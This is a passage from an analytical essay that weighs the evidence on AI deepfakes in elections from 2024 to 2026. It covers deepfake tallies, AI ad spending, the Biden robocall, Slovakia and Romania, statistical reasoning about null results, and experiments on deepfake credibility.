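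Many defenders of precaution therefore propose a minimum standard of plausibility. Steel's version of the precautionary principle sets this minimum through the level of evidence it requires. A simple cut-off, such as ignoring every risk below one in ten thousand, would be easier to apply, but anyone could have a large danger ignored by dividing it into small enough pieces. A thousand independent risks just below the cut-off add up to a chance of nearly 10 per cent that at least one of them happens. It is better to set a standard for the quality of the evidence, for example by requiring a mechanism that fits what scientists already know and includes at least some steps that someone has observed or could test.

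Rudner mentioned an example from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists had to consider whether the explosion could set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, with nuclear fusion spreading through the air. Nobody had ever observed such a disaster, but the proposed mechanism involved known physics, so it deserved investigation. Physicists calculated that the reaction would not sustain itself. Rudner wondered what probability they had required before going ahead, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

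A speculative harm from AI can meet this kind of standard before it has hurt anyone. For example, if testers find that a model gives novices accurate help with a difficult step in making a weapon, they have observed part of the mechanism that would cause the harm. An assertion that some future system might do something terrible does not meet the standard. A harm that meets it should be considered in deciding whether to adopt a rule, but the decision also depends on the burdens the rule would impose and how likely it is to work.

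Experts will disagree about whether some arguments meet the standard, and inductive risk applies to that judgment too. A panel will dismiss some real dangers before anyone has compared the consequences of acting and not acting if it applies the standard too strictly, and will spend public money on threats as implausible as the mugger's if it applies the standard too loosely.

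## How many AI fakes appeared in elections from 2024 on

Warnings about election deepfakes easily met a minimum standard of plausibility. A street magician in New Orleans needed only 20 minutes and a dollar to fake President Biden's voice for a January 2024 robocall, according to *‘Not the AI election’* (Tuquero, 2024), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It was unclear how often people would make such fakes. Several groups kept count during the 2024 elections, and their totals range from 27 to 231, mostly because they looked for different things in different places.

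### Counts from the 2024 elections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan sorted all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's worldwide tracker of AI use in elections by intent. They called a case deceptive if someone had used AI to make viewers believe something false, for example with a fabricated recording of a candidate. They found no such intent in 39 cases. Candidates or their supporters had used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently trying to improve the material rather than mislead anyone. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed messages at meet-and-greets and had a clone of his voice read them out. The non-deceptive cases also included parody, and chatbots that gave voters wrong answers about the election, which can cause unintended harm.

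Four of the other 39 were financial scams using politicians' faces, which leaves 35 cases of deceptive political content from a year of elections worldwide.

Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what each deceptive case would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. None came to more than a few hundred dollars. This argument about marginal risk works well for the cases on the list, since anyone serious about deceiving voters can afford $300. It works less well for schemes that need many fakes. A thousand fake recordings, each aimed at a different town, would cost $300,000 at that price and very little with AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the hard part has always been getting people to see false content, and that AI does not make that cheaper. Their reply is plausible, but a list of 78 separate cases cannot test it.

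They had also predicted before the elections that AI would not bring a flood of misinformation, so they were not neutral coders. An earlier version of their essay said most of the uses were not deceptive, but they later corrected "most" to "half".

Other groups used different criteria. The German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections worldwide, collected from September 2023 on. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, counted only items that had gone viral and found 27 across the UK, French and EU elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, collected nearly 1,000 false items about the US election and linked about 6 per cent of them, or roughly 60, to AI.

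Meta's own figure is lower. Nick Clegg, then its president for global affairs, wrote in December 2024 that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all fact-checked misinformation, as quoted by Tuquero. Both figures can be true because the News Literacy Project's 6 per cent is a share of falsehoods about one election, while Clegg's figure, as worded, is a share of all the misinformation that fact-checkers rated, presumably including false claims about health or natural disasters. Clegg also gave no total, so outsiders cannot calculate the number of items.

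The largest count covers only the 2024 US presidential election. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected deepfakes about the election that appeared on social media between May and December 2024. They found 414 items through an academic database of political deepfakes, the work of fact-checkers such as Snopes, and news alerts for the word "deepfake". They dropped 106 from outside the period, 59 that were no longer online and 18 because of the sites they came from. The remaining 231 were 169 still images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. Donald Trump appeared in 111 of them and Kamala Harris in 79.

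People posted nearly two-thirds of these deepfakes (149 of 231) on six days between 14 and 20 August, including 50 on 18 August. The researchers found none on at least half of the days in the study period.

Postiglione and colleagues conclude that deepfakes, and the likes and comments on them, tend to surge before key campaign events. The August burst peaked the day before the Democratic convention opened on 19 August. But the study lists 21 key events, 11 of them between 11 July and 22 August, so any burst in those six weeks would have fallen within about a week of one. A new image generator, or one popular post that others imitated, could produce the same pattern. One busy week is also weak evidence about timing in general, and the researchers note that they studied correlation, not causation.

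Kapoor and Narayanan were surprised that WIRED's database listed only 78 deepfakes. They suggested that either the problem was smaller than people had feared or the database had many gaps, and noted that the German Marshall Fund's list was of similar size. Yet a search of one country over eight months found three times as many items as WIRED had for the whole world. Some of this difference arises because WIRED's entries were articles, and one article can describe many images. Even so, 78 is not a reliable count of the deepfakes in the 2024 elections.

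### Deepfakes and cheap fakes

A *cheap fake* is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or relabelling real footage. During the 2024 campaign, someone slowed down a speech by Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi said that Narendra Modi would not win the election. Someone cut the word "not" from the video so that Gandhi seemed to predict Modi's victory.

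Cheap fakes were much more common than deepfakes in all three comparisons in Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the News Literacy Project's US collection, cheap fakes outnumbered AI-generated items by seven to one. An Indian fact-checker reviewed about ten times as many cheap fakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes outnumbered deepfakes by more than 20 to 1.

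Foreign governments mostly did not use AI either. Tuquero reports that the influence operations US intelligence agencies identified in 2024 relied more often on actors in staged videos than on AI. In one video, a woman falsely claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run crash. Analysts traced the video to a Russian network they call Storm-1516. In September 2024, the US Foreign Malign Influence Center, which assesses such operations, said that AI had not "revolutionized" them.

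These comparisons are good evidence that people who wanted to mislead voters in 2024 did not need AI, but weaker evidence of how much misleading content AI added. A ratio of seven to one could mean that a few propagandists switched to AI and the total stayed the same, or that AI increased the total by a seventh.

The ratios may also understate AI's share. Fact-checkers can expose a cheap fake by finding the original footage, but a wholly synthetic clip has no original, so they need other evidence, such as a denial from the person it depicts or a visible flaw in the image. Sources also disagree about what to include in the comparison. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss staged videos along with cheap fakes, while PolitiFact uses the term only for authentic material that someone has deceptively edited, so the hit-and-run video counts only under Kapoor and Narayanan's broader grouping.

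### What the counts miss

Most trackers start from news stories and fact-checks, which lowers their counts because a fake usually enters the record only after a journalist has noticed it. Journalists generally can't see what people forward in private WhatsApp groups unless a recipient passes it on. A fake that fools everyone who receives it may never reach a fact-checker. A fake in a local race or a less widely spoken language is also less likely to attract attention than one of a presidential candidate.

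Similar totals from different trackers do little to rule out such gaps, because the trackers draw on the same newspapers and fact-checkers. Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. If two trackers with 78 and 133 entries had 40 in common, this method would put the total number of fakes at about 260 (78 × 133 ÷ 40). But it works only if the two samples are independent. If both trackers find the fakes that made headlines and miss the rest, their overlap will be large and the estimate far too low.

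Counts can also be too high. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED had listed a video as AI-generated when it showed a hired stage actor. Many entries are things few people would call a threat to democracy. Tuquero reports that satire is the most common category in the academic database that Postiglione and colleagues used, ahead of attempts to damage someone's reputation.

Deciding what to count can be hard. In August 2024, for example, Trump shared a set of pictures suggesting that Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Some were AI-generated images of women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts, and one of the posts he shared carried a "satire" label. Two were real photographs of a Trump supporter. Kapoor and Narayanan could not tell whether the picture of Swift herself was made with AI or ordinary editing software. Someone tracking fakes could reasonably count all this as one incident, as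 several deepfakes, or as satire that a candidate had presented as fact. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, groups videos from more than one campaign into a single incident record.

A count of items does not measure how many people saw them. Trump's post went out from a presidential candidate's account, while another image in the same database might have reached a few dozen people. A hundred images with that small a reach would dominate a count but barely affect what voters saw. Counting items probably made AI look more important in 2024 than it was. Herbert Chang, a social scientist at Dartmouth College, told Tuquero that accounts with large followings used AI less, and a study Chang co-wrote found that AI-generated images spread less widely than traditional memes.

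Likes and comments come closer to measuring reach, but they are also imperfect. Postiglione and colleagues counted a deepfake that appeared on several platforms as one item and took its engagement figures from the platform where they could still open it. This avoids double counting but leaves out the audience elsewhere. They also had to exclude the 59 items that had gone offline. If platforms removed the most harmful fakes fastest, the engagement data omit those fakes. Comments also don't show that people were fooled, since some commenters may be laughing at the deepfake.

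A count of fakes can't include the *liar's dividend*, the advantage someone gains by dismissing true evidence as fake. For example, Trump falsely said that a crowd of Harris supporters was AI-generated, but a tracker would have nothing to list because the episode involved no deepfake.

Many people had also already acted on the warnings, which may have lowered the 2024 totals. Tuquero reports that 16 states had passed laws on AI in elections, that Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, and that Meta and OpenAI said their tools had rejected hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the candidates. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University researcher who helped build the academic database, thinks these efforts mattered. The rejected requests are weak evidence for this, since a user could try another tool, and PolitiFact's reporters easily got Meta's to make pictures supporting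 the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Ohio. Few fakes would appear whether the threat was never serious or people successfully prevented it, so a low count alone doesn't show that the warning was a false alarm.

### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Two years later, American campaigns were using AI openly and paying to air the results on television. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that candidates in the state's primaries used AI to mock their opponents and dramatise their attacks. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, published its first count of the cycle's AI ads in May. Its researchers follow news reports of AI ads, search for ads with an AI disclaimer and watch for deepfakes in the ads they already monitor. They take their estimates of spending on each ad from AdImpact, a media-tracking firm.

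The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) gives the May figures, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) gives the September figures. The October count appears in two news reports, Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026) and Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

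| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | more than $137 million | 81% | 27% |

The final total was $187 million, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), which summarises an article from the journalism institute Poynter. It also reports that 90 per cent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, which is hard to reconcile with the 81 per cent counted in October. To reach 90 per cent, those groups would have had to release about 200 more ads in the last few weeks while nobody else released any. They already accounted for 88 per cent of the spending in October, so the 90 per cent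 may well be a share of spending rather than of the number of ads.

Spending on AI ads is still a small part of American political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put all ad spending for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported an AdImpact estimate of more than $10 billion. AI ads therefore made up between 2 and 3 per cent of spending, or less. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads had not swayed voters.

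Even so, the total rose more than 3,000-fold from the 2024 cycle, for which the same project had identified less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads.

Better searching probably explains part of the jump from 33 ads to 164. In May 2026, when the researchers described the AI count as a "new line of analysis", their coders had only just started to look for AI in ads. By September the coders were flagging suspected cases themselves and the team was confirming them. Better searching may also explain part of the fall in the share with disclaimers, because labelled ads are the easiest to find and so make up more of an early count. The researchers say even their later totals are undercounts, because they can catch an obvious deepfake, such as an ad showing a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back, but miss subtler uses.

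Better searching cannot explain most of the growth, though. For spending to have been level, the researchers would have had to overlook more than $180 million of AI ads in 2024. Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, told Rogelberg that campaigns are slow to adopt new technology because they worry about ethics and about how their own voters will react. By 2026 these worries were evidently no longer holding many campaigns back. A forecast of AI ad spending at the next national election based on the 2024 figure would have been too low by a factor of thousands. This is a serious weakness in any policy of waiting for measured harm when the measurements come from a technology's first years.

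### Open attacks and covert deception

Much of this money did not pay for the fakes people had feared in 2024, ones that voters would take for real. The Wesleyan total covers any ad made at least partly with AI. Some used AI only to make generic footage, such as a handshake, that a campaign would once have bought from a stock library. Others placed a real politician in an invented scene, but the May and September reports give no separate figure for them.

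Several of the best-known examples targeted James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. In an ad from his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, a lifelike fake of Talarico rewrites the Book of Genesis, declares God nonbinary and draws in a Bible with crayons. A notice about AI appears 20 seconds in. Few viewers are likely to have mistaken this for real footage, but it is less clear whether the ad misrepresented his views. Rogelberg calls the speech fabricated, while Dale Leal writes that the ad quotes remarks Talarico had made and puts them in an unbelievable setting. PolitiFact describes six more AI ads mocking him, from a group called Citizens for Sanity. In one, he appears to call Jesus a "radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him.

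Another ad, from the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, was less of a caricature and showed a realistic Talarico reading out social media posts he had written years earlier. According to The Express Tribune's *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*, the words "AI-generated" appeared in a corner, in type that was easy to miss. A viewer could learn what he had actually posted but falsely remember seeing him say it.

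The clearest case of deception among these examples had no AI label, and a viewer could easily believe it. It showed New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, walking with New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him "don't say affordable". Walker (2026) explains in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that no such walk took place and that there is no record of Hochul saying this.

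Disclaimers are a poor way to sort honest ads from dishonest ones. About 160 of the 220 ads in the October count had none, but some of those may have used AI only for a background. The Paxton and Senate committee ads had disclaimers, but a viewer who looked away could miss them. Unlike with an anonymous fake, viewers can usually find out who is behind a paid ad, so the target can answer the sponsor, as Talarico did, or threaten to sue. Rebecca Cooke, a Democratic candidate for the House in Wisconsin, sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter over his AI ads.

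The figures for 2024 and 2026 therefore measure different things. Most of the 2024 trackers counted images, clips or news reports about them, largely from unpaid posts, and some tried to judge whether the maker meant to deceive. The Wesleyan researchers count paid ads and the money spent on them, whatever the intent. Only their two totals, under $50,000 and $187 million, can be compared over time, even roughly, and they cover only advertising. To learn whether covert fakes also became more common, someone would have to repeat one of the 2024 searches for 2026, with the same sources and the same definition of a deepfake.

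## Whether AI fakes changed votes or trust

People who say that AI fakes have already damaged an election usually cite a robocall in New Hampshire, an audio clip in Slovakia or a cancelled presidential vote in Romania. Investigators have learned a lot about how each operation worked, but much less about whether it changed anyone's vote.

### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 automated calls went out to likely Democratic voters. A clone of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November, as if they could not vote in both elections. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged the calls, wrote the script, which included Biden's favourite word "malarkey", and paid $150 for the recording. He had the calls display the phone number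 of an organiser of the campaign to write in Biden's name, because people are more likely to answer a local number.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, which he says he will not pay. A state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that the message never gave Biden's name. He then lost a civil case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire. A magistrate judge recommended judgment against him in a *Report and Recommendation* (2025), and the district judge approved it in an *Order* (2025) that November. Kramer had not answered the suit, so the court took the plaintiffs' allegations as true without a trial.

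The Voting Rights Act forbids even an attempt to intimidate voters, so the civil case did not depend on whether anyone had stayed at home. The three voters who sued had all realised that the call was fake, and they all voted.

Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate, according to Fortune (2024). Biden's margin is poor evidence that the calls had no effect on turnout. About 124,000 people voted. If one call in twenty had kept someone at home, turnout would have fallen by fewer than 500 votes, or about 0.4 per cent, which is too small a drop to notice in the totals.

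Researchers could have run a better test by comparing turnout among people who got the call with turnout among people on Kramer's list who didn't. State records show who voted, though not for whom. Kramer had originally asked for about 25,000 calls, and if his list was that long, roughly 15,000 people on it never got one. With groups of that size, researchers would probably detect a two-percentage-point drop in turnout. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

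Kramer testified that he had wanted to give people a wake-up call about AI. The FCC concluded that he had meant to defraud voters and cause harm. If Kramer was telling the truth, the best-known AI attack on an American election was meant to show that such attacks were possible. It did show that, but it is weak evidence of how often people who want to keep voters at home will use the method.

### The fake recording in Slovakia

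The Slovak case looks more serious because the target lost. On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová. The conversation never took place. Šimečka's party came second to Smer, the party of the pro-Russian former prime minister Robert Fico. The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023) did not answer the question in its title, but The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) stated as fact that the fake had swung the election.

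*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traced the clip to a hidden Telegram account. A former justice minister, Štefan Harabin, forwarded it to his followers just after noon, and a former member of parliament gave it a much larger audience on Facebook that afternoon. The police published a warning about AI fakes within an hour of the Facebook posts. By ten that evening, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had explained that the recording was not authentic. One of them put the total at more than 100,000 views. Nobody has established who made the clip. On the day it spread, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election, but Slovak officials could not prove a connection to the clip.

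Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes. If the clip decided which party came first only by switching voters from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, it must have switched about 74,000 people, or three-quarters of an audience of 100,000. The audience may have been larger, since nobody could count everyone who received the clip by email or private message, and an information-security expert told The Times that hundreds of thousands had heard it. But even with 300,000 listeners, a quarter would have had to switch within two days. That is hard to believe, although a much smaller effect could still have moved a seat from one party to another.

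Much of the suspicion came from exit polls, which put Progressive Slovakia one or two points ahead, while the count put it five points behind. Persuasion cannot explain this gap, because exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and someone the clip had won over to Smer two days earlier would have reported a vote for Smer. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point instead to distrustful Fico supporters who would not talk to pollsters.

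Polls taken before the clip appeared are a better baseline. Six polls completed in the preceding week gave Smer an average lead of 1.4 points, and it finished somewhat further ahead. But the polls ranged from Smer trailing by 0.3 points to leading by 6.5, a spread wider than the gap between their average and the result.

The clip might also have brought out Fico's supporters without changing anyone's mind. A Slovak fact-checker suggested this to The Times, and *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, a paper on the case, argues the same but calls its analysis speculative. Progressive Slovakia's vice-president thought the fake had failed, because the party's analysis suggested that the party had done better among undecided voters in the last days. This denial is more credible than most because a losing party has reason to blame a fake, but it relies on one party's private analysis.

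De Nadal and Jančárik call the idea that a deepfake swung Slovakia's election too simple. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and pro-Russian websites had been active for more than a decade. They also criticise researchers who dismiss such fakes on the grounds that few people consume misinformation. They argue that this finding comes from a limited range of countries and that much misinformation has moved to encrypted apps.

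### Romania's annulled election

Romania's case had much larger consequences, but the allegations were mainly about covert promotion on TikTok, not deepfakes. In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election with 23 per cent of the vote, four points ahead of the runner-up, as GZERO Media reported in *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election* (2024). The Constitutional Court refused to annul the result on 2 December, then annulled it four days later. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) called the ruling unprecedented in European constitutional history.

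The court relied on declassified files that alleged covert online campaigns, foreign interference and illegal campaign financing, according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*. But Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the files contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference.

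The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded with general standards for cancelling elections. JURIST reported in *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025) that the commission started from the principle that voters must be able to trust that their vote is final. Romania Insider thought the court had breached most of the standards, but Marica noted in *Venice Commission clarifies conditions for constitutional courts to cancel elections* that the commission did not examine the facts of the case.

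Even if every allegation is true, the case is weak evidence about AI fakes, because a covert network can promote genuine videos of a candidate just as well as fake ones. Nobody knows how many of Georgescu's votes came from the promotion. According to an explainer from the University of Portsmouth, his rise came from scepticism about state agencies and established parties, and the annulment made that scepticism worse. The annulment also voided the votes that nearly 48,000 Romanians abroad had already cast in the second round. A court that acts on disputed evidence can therefore damage trust too.

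### Why election results rarely settle the matter

Nobody can rerun an election without the fakes to see what would have changed. In the 2026 midterms, Republican-affiliated groups paid for most of the AI ads, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms anyway, so the result doesn't show that the ads failed. The Democrats also did better than polls had predicted, according to *After the Vote*, by Open Measures, a company that monitors social media. That isn't proof that the ads backfired, since polls also miss when there are no AI ads.

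A shift of less than a point can decide a close election, but effects that small are especially hard to detect. A typical poll surveys about 1,000 people, so in a close race its estimate of a candidate's support can easily be three points too high or too low by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point fall in support between two polls, a pollster would need to survey about 39,000 people each time. Even then, the pollster could not tell whether a fake, a debate or bad economic news had caused the fall.

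Asking people whether a fake fooled them does not show whether it influenced them either. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) that viewers who know an ad is synthetic may still come away with negative feelings about the politician in it.

Researchers could learn more by comparing neighbouring counties with similar voters, which are often in different television markets and so see different ads. If AI ads ran in only one market, researchers could check whether the vote moved differently there. A campaign could measure the effect even more reliably by choosing at random which areas saw the ads. No published study appears to have done either for the AI ads of 2026. Two weeks after the vote, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reported on a meeting of researchers held just before the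 vote and said that fundamental questions remained about the technology's effectiveness.

### How far a null result should move belief

A *null result* is a study or observation that finds no effect. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on its statistical power.

If someone thinks it equally likely that fakes did and did not affect an election, a study that finds no effect should lower their belief in one only from 50 to 41 per cent if it had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. In 200 such elections, 100 with a real effect and 100 without, one study of each would miss 70 real effects and correctly find nothing in the 100 elections without one. Real effects would therefore be present in 70 of the 170 elections where the study found nothing, or 41 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, only 20 effects would be missed, and belief should fall to 20 out of 120,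 or 17 per cent.

In general, if p is the probability someone gave to a real effect beforehand and w is the power of the study, the probability after a null result is

p(1 − w) / [p(1 − w) + (1 − p)]

This assumes that the study never finds an effect where none exists. Allowing for the usual 5 per cent false-positive rate raises both figures by about one point. The starting belief matters more, since someone who began 90 per cent confident of an effect should still be 64 per cent confident after a null result from the more powerful study.

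Larger effects are also easier to detect. Anyone following the 2024 results would probably have noticed if a fake had cut a candidate's support by ten points overnight, but would almost certainly have missed a drop of half a point. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against the most dramatic predictions but weak evidence about small effects.

Several weak studies can together provide stronger evidence than any one of them. Suppose five independent studies each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting an effect that was present in all five elections. The chance that all of them would miss it is about 17 per cent, so if none found an effect, a reader who had thought it 50 per cent likely should lower that to about 14 per cent. But if all five relied on national polls, they would tend to miss the same small effects, and the fifth study would add little evidence.

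If an event has occurred in none of n independent trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on its probability in each trial is roughly 3/n, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. Suppose observers looked at 60 elections and found none that a fake had swung. The upper bound is then about 5 per cent per election, because at that rate there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no swung elections in 60. That bound is less reassuring than it sounds, since a true rate of 5 per cent would mean an average of three swung elections in every 60.

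The bound also assumes that observers would have noticed every case. If they would have noticed only 30 per cent of cases, the bound rises to about 16 per cent. It applies only to elections like the 60 in the sample, and a bound based on 2024 data may already be out of date because AI advertising grew between 2024 and 2026.

### Rival explanations for 2024

Few researchers claim that AI fakes visibly changed a national election result in 2024. Researchers disagree about why no such effect was visible, and their explanations have different implications for later elections.

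Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that AI fakes have limited effect mainly because of demand and distribution. People who want false stories look for ones that suit their views, and the internet already supplies plenty, so adding more changes little. Like Kapoor and Narayanan, they see finding an audience as the hard part, since a new fake competes with everything else people could be watching. Even political advertising, which has billions of dollars spent on it, has small effects on voters. If this account is right, better AI models will not make fakes much more dangerous. Simon and Altay were already sceptical before the 2024 elections, so the outcome matched their existing view.

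The fakes may have been too crude, which is a more worrying explanation because models keep improving. Simon and Altay doubt that quality matters much, since crude fakes and plain lies already do well. They argue that a poor phone video shared by the BBC would have far more effect than a polished one from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. The Slovak clip partly supports them, since it spread widely even though its sound was poor enough to need subtitles. But Simon and Altay concede that propagandists may have little reason to settle for crude fakes when a convincing one takes minutes to make. They leave open whether better fakes would persuade more people.

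Precautions may also have worked. *AI and the 2024 Election Part III*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, credits AI companies' restrictions on their tools, public awareness and fast rebuttals with limiting the harm. In late October, people shared a fake video of an election worker destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county and local police quickly identified it as fake and told the public. If such efforts kept the harm small, a government that dismissed the warnings as a false alarm might drop the measures that had worked.

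The case for state laws is weaker than the case for awareness and rebuttal. Twenty states had laws on deceptive AI content in elections, but R Street found no documented enforcement. In Indiana, Mike Braun's campaign for governor aired an ad with an altered image of his opponent's supporters and omitted the disclaimer that state law required. The campaign added the disclaimer later and paid no penalty. The laws may still have deterred some American campaigns, but they could hardly deter foreign ones.

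Researchers could separate some of these explanations:

- **State laws:** They could search for unlabelled fakes in the same way in states with and without a law, before and after it took effect. R Street saw no clear difference in 2024, but campaigns used so little AI that year that the comparison had little power.
- **Company restrictions:** AI companies could help researchers follow what users did after a tool refused a request. If most of them made the fake with another tool, the refusals prevented little.
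- **Distribution:** A campaign that buys television time does not need anyone to share its fake. If distribution was the main obstacle in 2024, paid AI ads should have had larger effects in 2026 than unpaid fakes had before.
- **Quality and demand:** Researchers could release clearly labelled parodies of varying realism through the same accounts. If realism made little difference and the audience consisted mostly of people who already agreed, demand would be the better explanation.

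The results might differ between countries. A precaution that worked in Pennsylvania might have failed in Slovakia, where rebuttals were fast but people had very little trust in the institutions making them.

### Trust in elections and in real recordings

Fakes could do damage without changing any votes if they made people stop trusting elections or genuine recordings. In a survey of eight countries that Simon and Altay cite, 84 per cent of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. But this concern does not show that trust has fallen, and warnings about AI may have caused some of it. Simon and Altay argue that alarmist coverage could itself reduce trust in democracy.

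R Street reports that the share of US voters who thought the election was well run rose from 59 per cent in 2020 to 88 per cent in 2024, largely because Republicans who supported Trump regained faith in the process. A rise that large would mask a loss of one or two points from deepfakes.

Open Measures saw many rumours of fraud around the 2026 midterms, but those it describes were about power cuts, faulty machines and supposedly implausible vote totals. They faded after Trump told reporters he was willing to accept the results. The timing suggests political leaders had more influence over these rumours than any piece of media did, though the result was also clear by then.

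Kőváry Sólymos cites a survey in which up to 54 per cent of voters in Slovakia feared election fraud. The clip about vote-rigging may have added to that fear, but several parties had also campaigned on it, and De Nadal and Jančárik report that, before the vote, more than half the population believed false stories about election manipulation.

Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor interviewed by Walker, considers the liar's dividend (the ability to dismiss real evidence as fake) a greater harm than people being fooled by AI-made media. Trump falsely claimed that a Harris crowd was AI-generated, but this was a poor test of the tactic because everyone in the crowd could contradict him. Michael Colborne, a journalist at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Kőváry Sólymos that people were already rejecting material as AI without proof. These anecdotes show that people make such denials, but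 not how often audiences believe them.

Slovak politicians did the reverse by sharing a fake recording as real. Facebook labelled it false on the first day, but the former member of parliament whose posts spread it still had it on his profile more than a month later.

A denial is most likely to succeed when few people witnessed the event, as with a leaked recording of a private conversation. If the Slovak recording had been genuine, Šimečka and Tódová could have issued the same denials. The AFP fact-checker who examined it knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI-generated audio, so he relied on outside experts and on signs such as unnatural intonation.

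## What experiments show about AI persuasion and deepfakes

A *randomised experiment* has the comparison group that an election lacks. Researchers randomly assign each participant to see either a fake or something else. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age and everything else, so if their opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, the fake caused the difference. The size of that difference is the *effect size*.

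The result also depends on what the comparison group sees. If the group sees nothing political, the experiment shows whether AI persuades at all. If the group sees an ordinary campaign ad or a written lie, the experiment shows whether AI persuades better than older methods, which is the question of marginal risk.

### Fake videos and fake headlines

Barari, Lucas and Munger, in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. They showed Americans invented scandals about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a video, an audio clip or a written headline. More than 40 per cent of a representative sample believed the scandals, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The blog post *Are Deepfakes More Influential Than Other Forms Of Disinformation?* gives rates of 42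 per cent for video, 44 per cent for audio and 42 per cent for text. The video made people think slightly worse of Warren than the other fakes did, but had no more effect than a traditional attack ad.

People believed a plain headline just as often as the video, so putting the lie on video did not make it more credible. The 42 per cent figure alone is therefore not evidence of a serious new danger.

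The videos date from 2021 or earlier, and today's tools produce better ones. More realism might not make them much more convincing, though, since a headline has no visual flaws to give it away and still failed to convince most people. The experiment also showed every version to participants, whereas outside it a version reaches only the people it spreads to. If people share a shocking video more than a headline, the video could do more damage even if it is no more believable.

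In another task, participants tried to pick out the deepfakes from a mix of real and fake news clips and often confused the two. People with strong digital skills did much better, but greater political knowledge did not help.

### False denials and AI labels

Researchers have also tested the liar's dividend. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) attributes the term to the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, and reports several studies in which politicians gained support by falsely claiming that real scandals about them were fake. The gain was not limited to one party's supporters.

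The denials were less believable when the evidence was a video than when it was a written report. That is reassuring for now, but it presumably depends on people trusting video more than text, and convincing fakes could weaken that trust. In a real campaign, witnesses and journalists can rebut a false denial, so it may help the person making it less than it does in an experiment.

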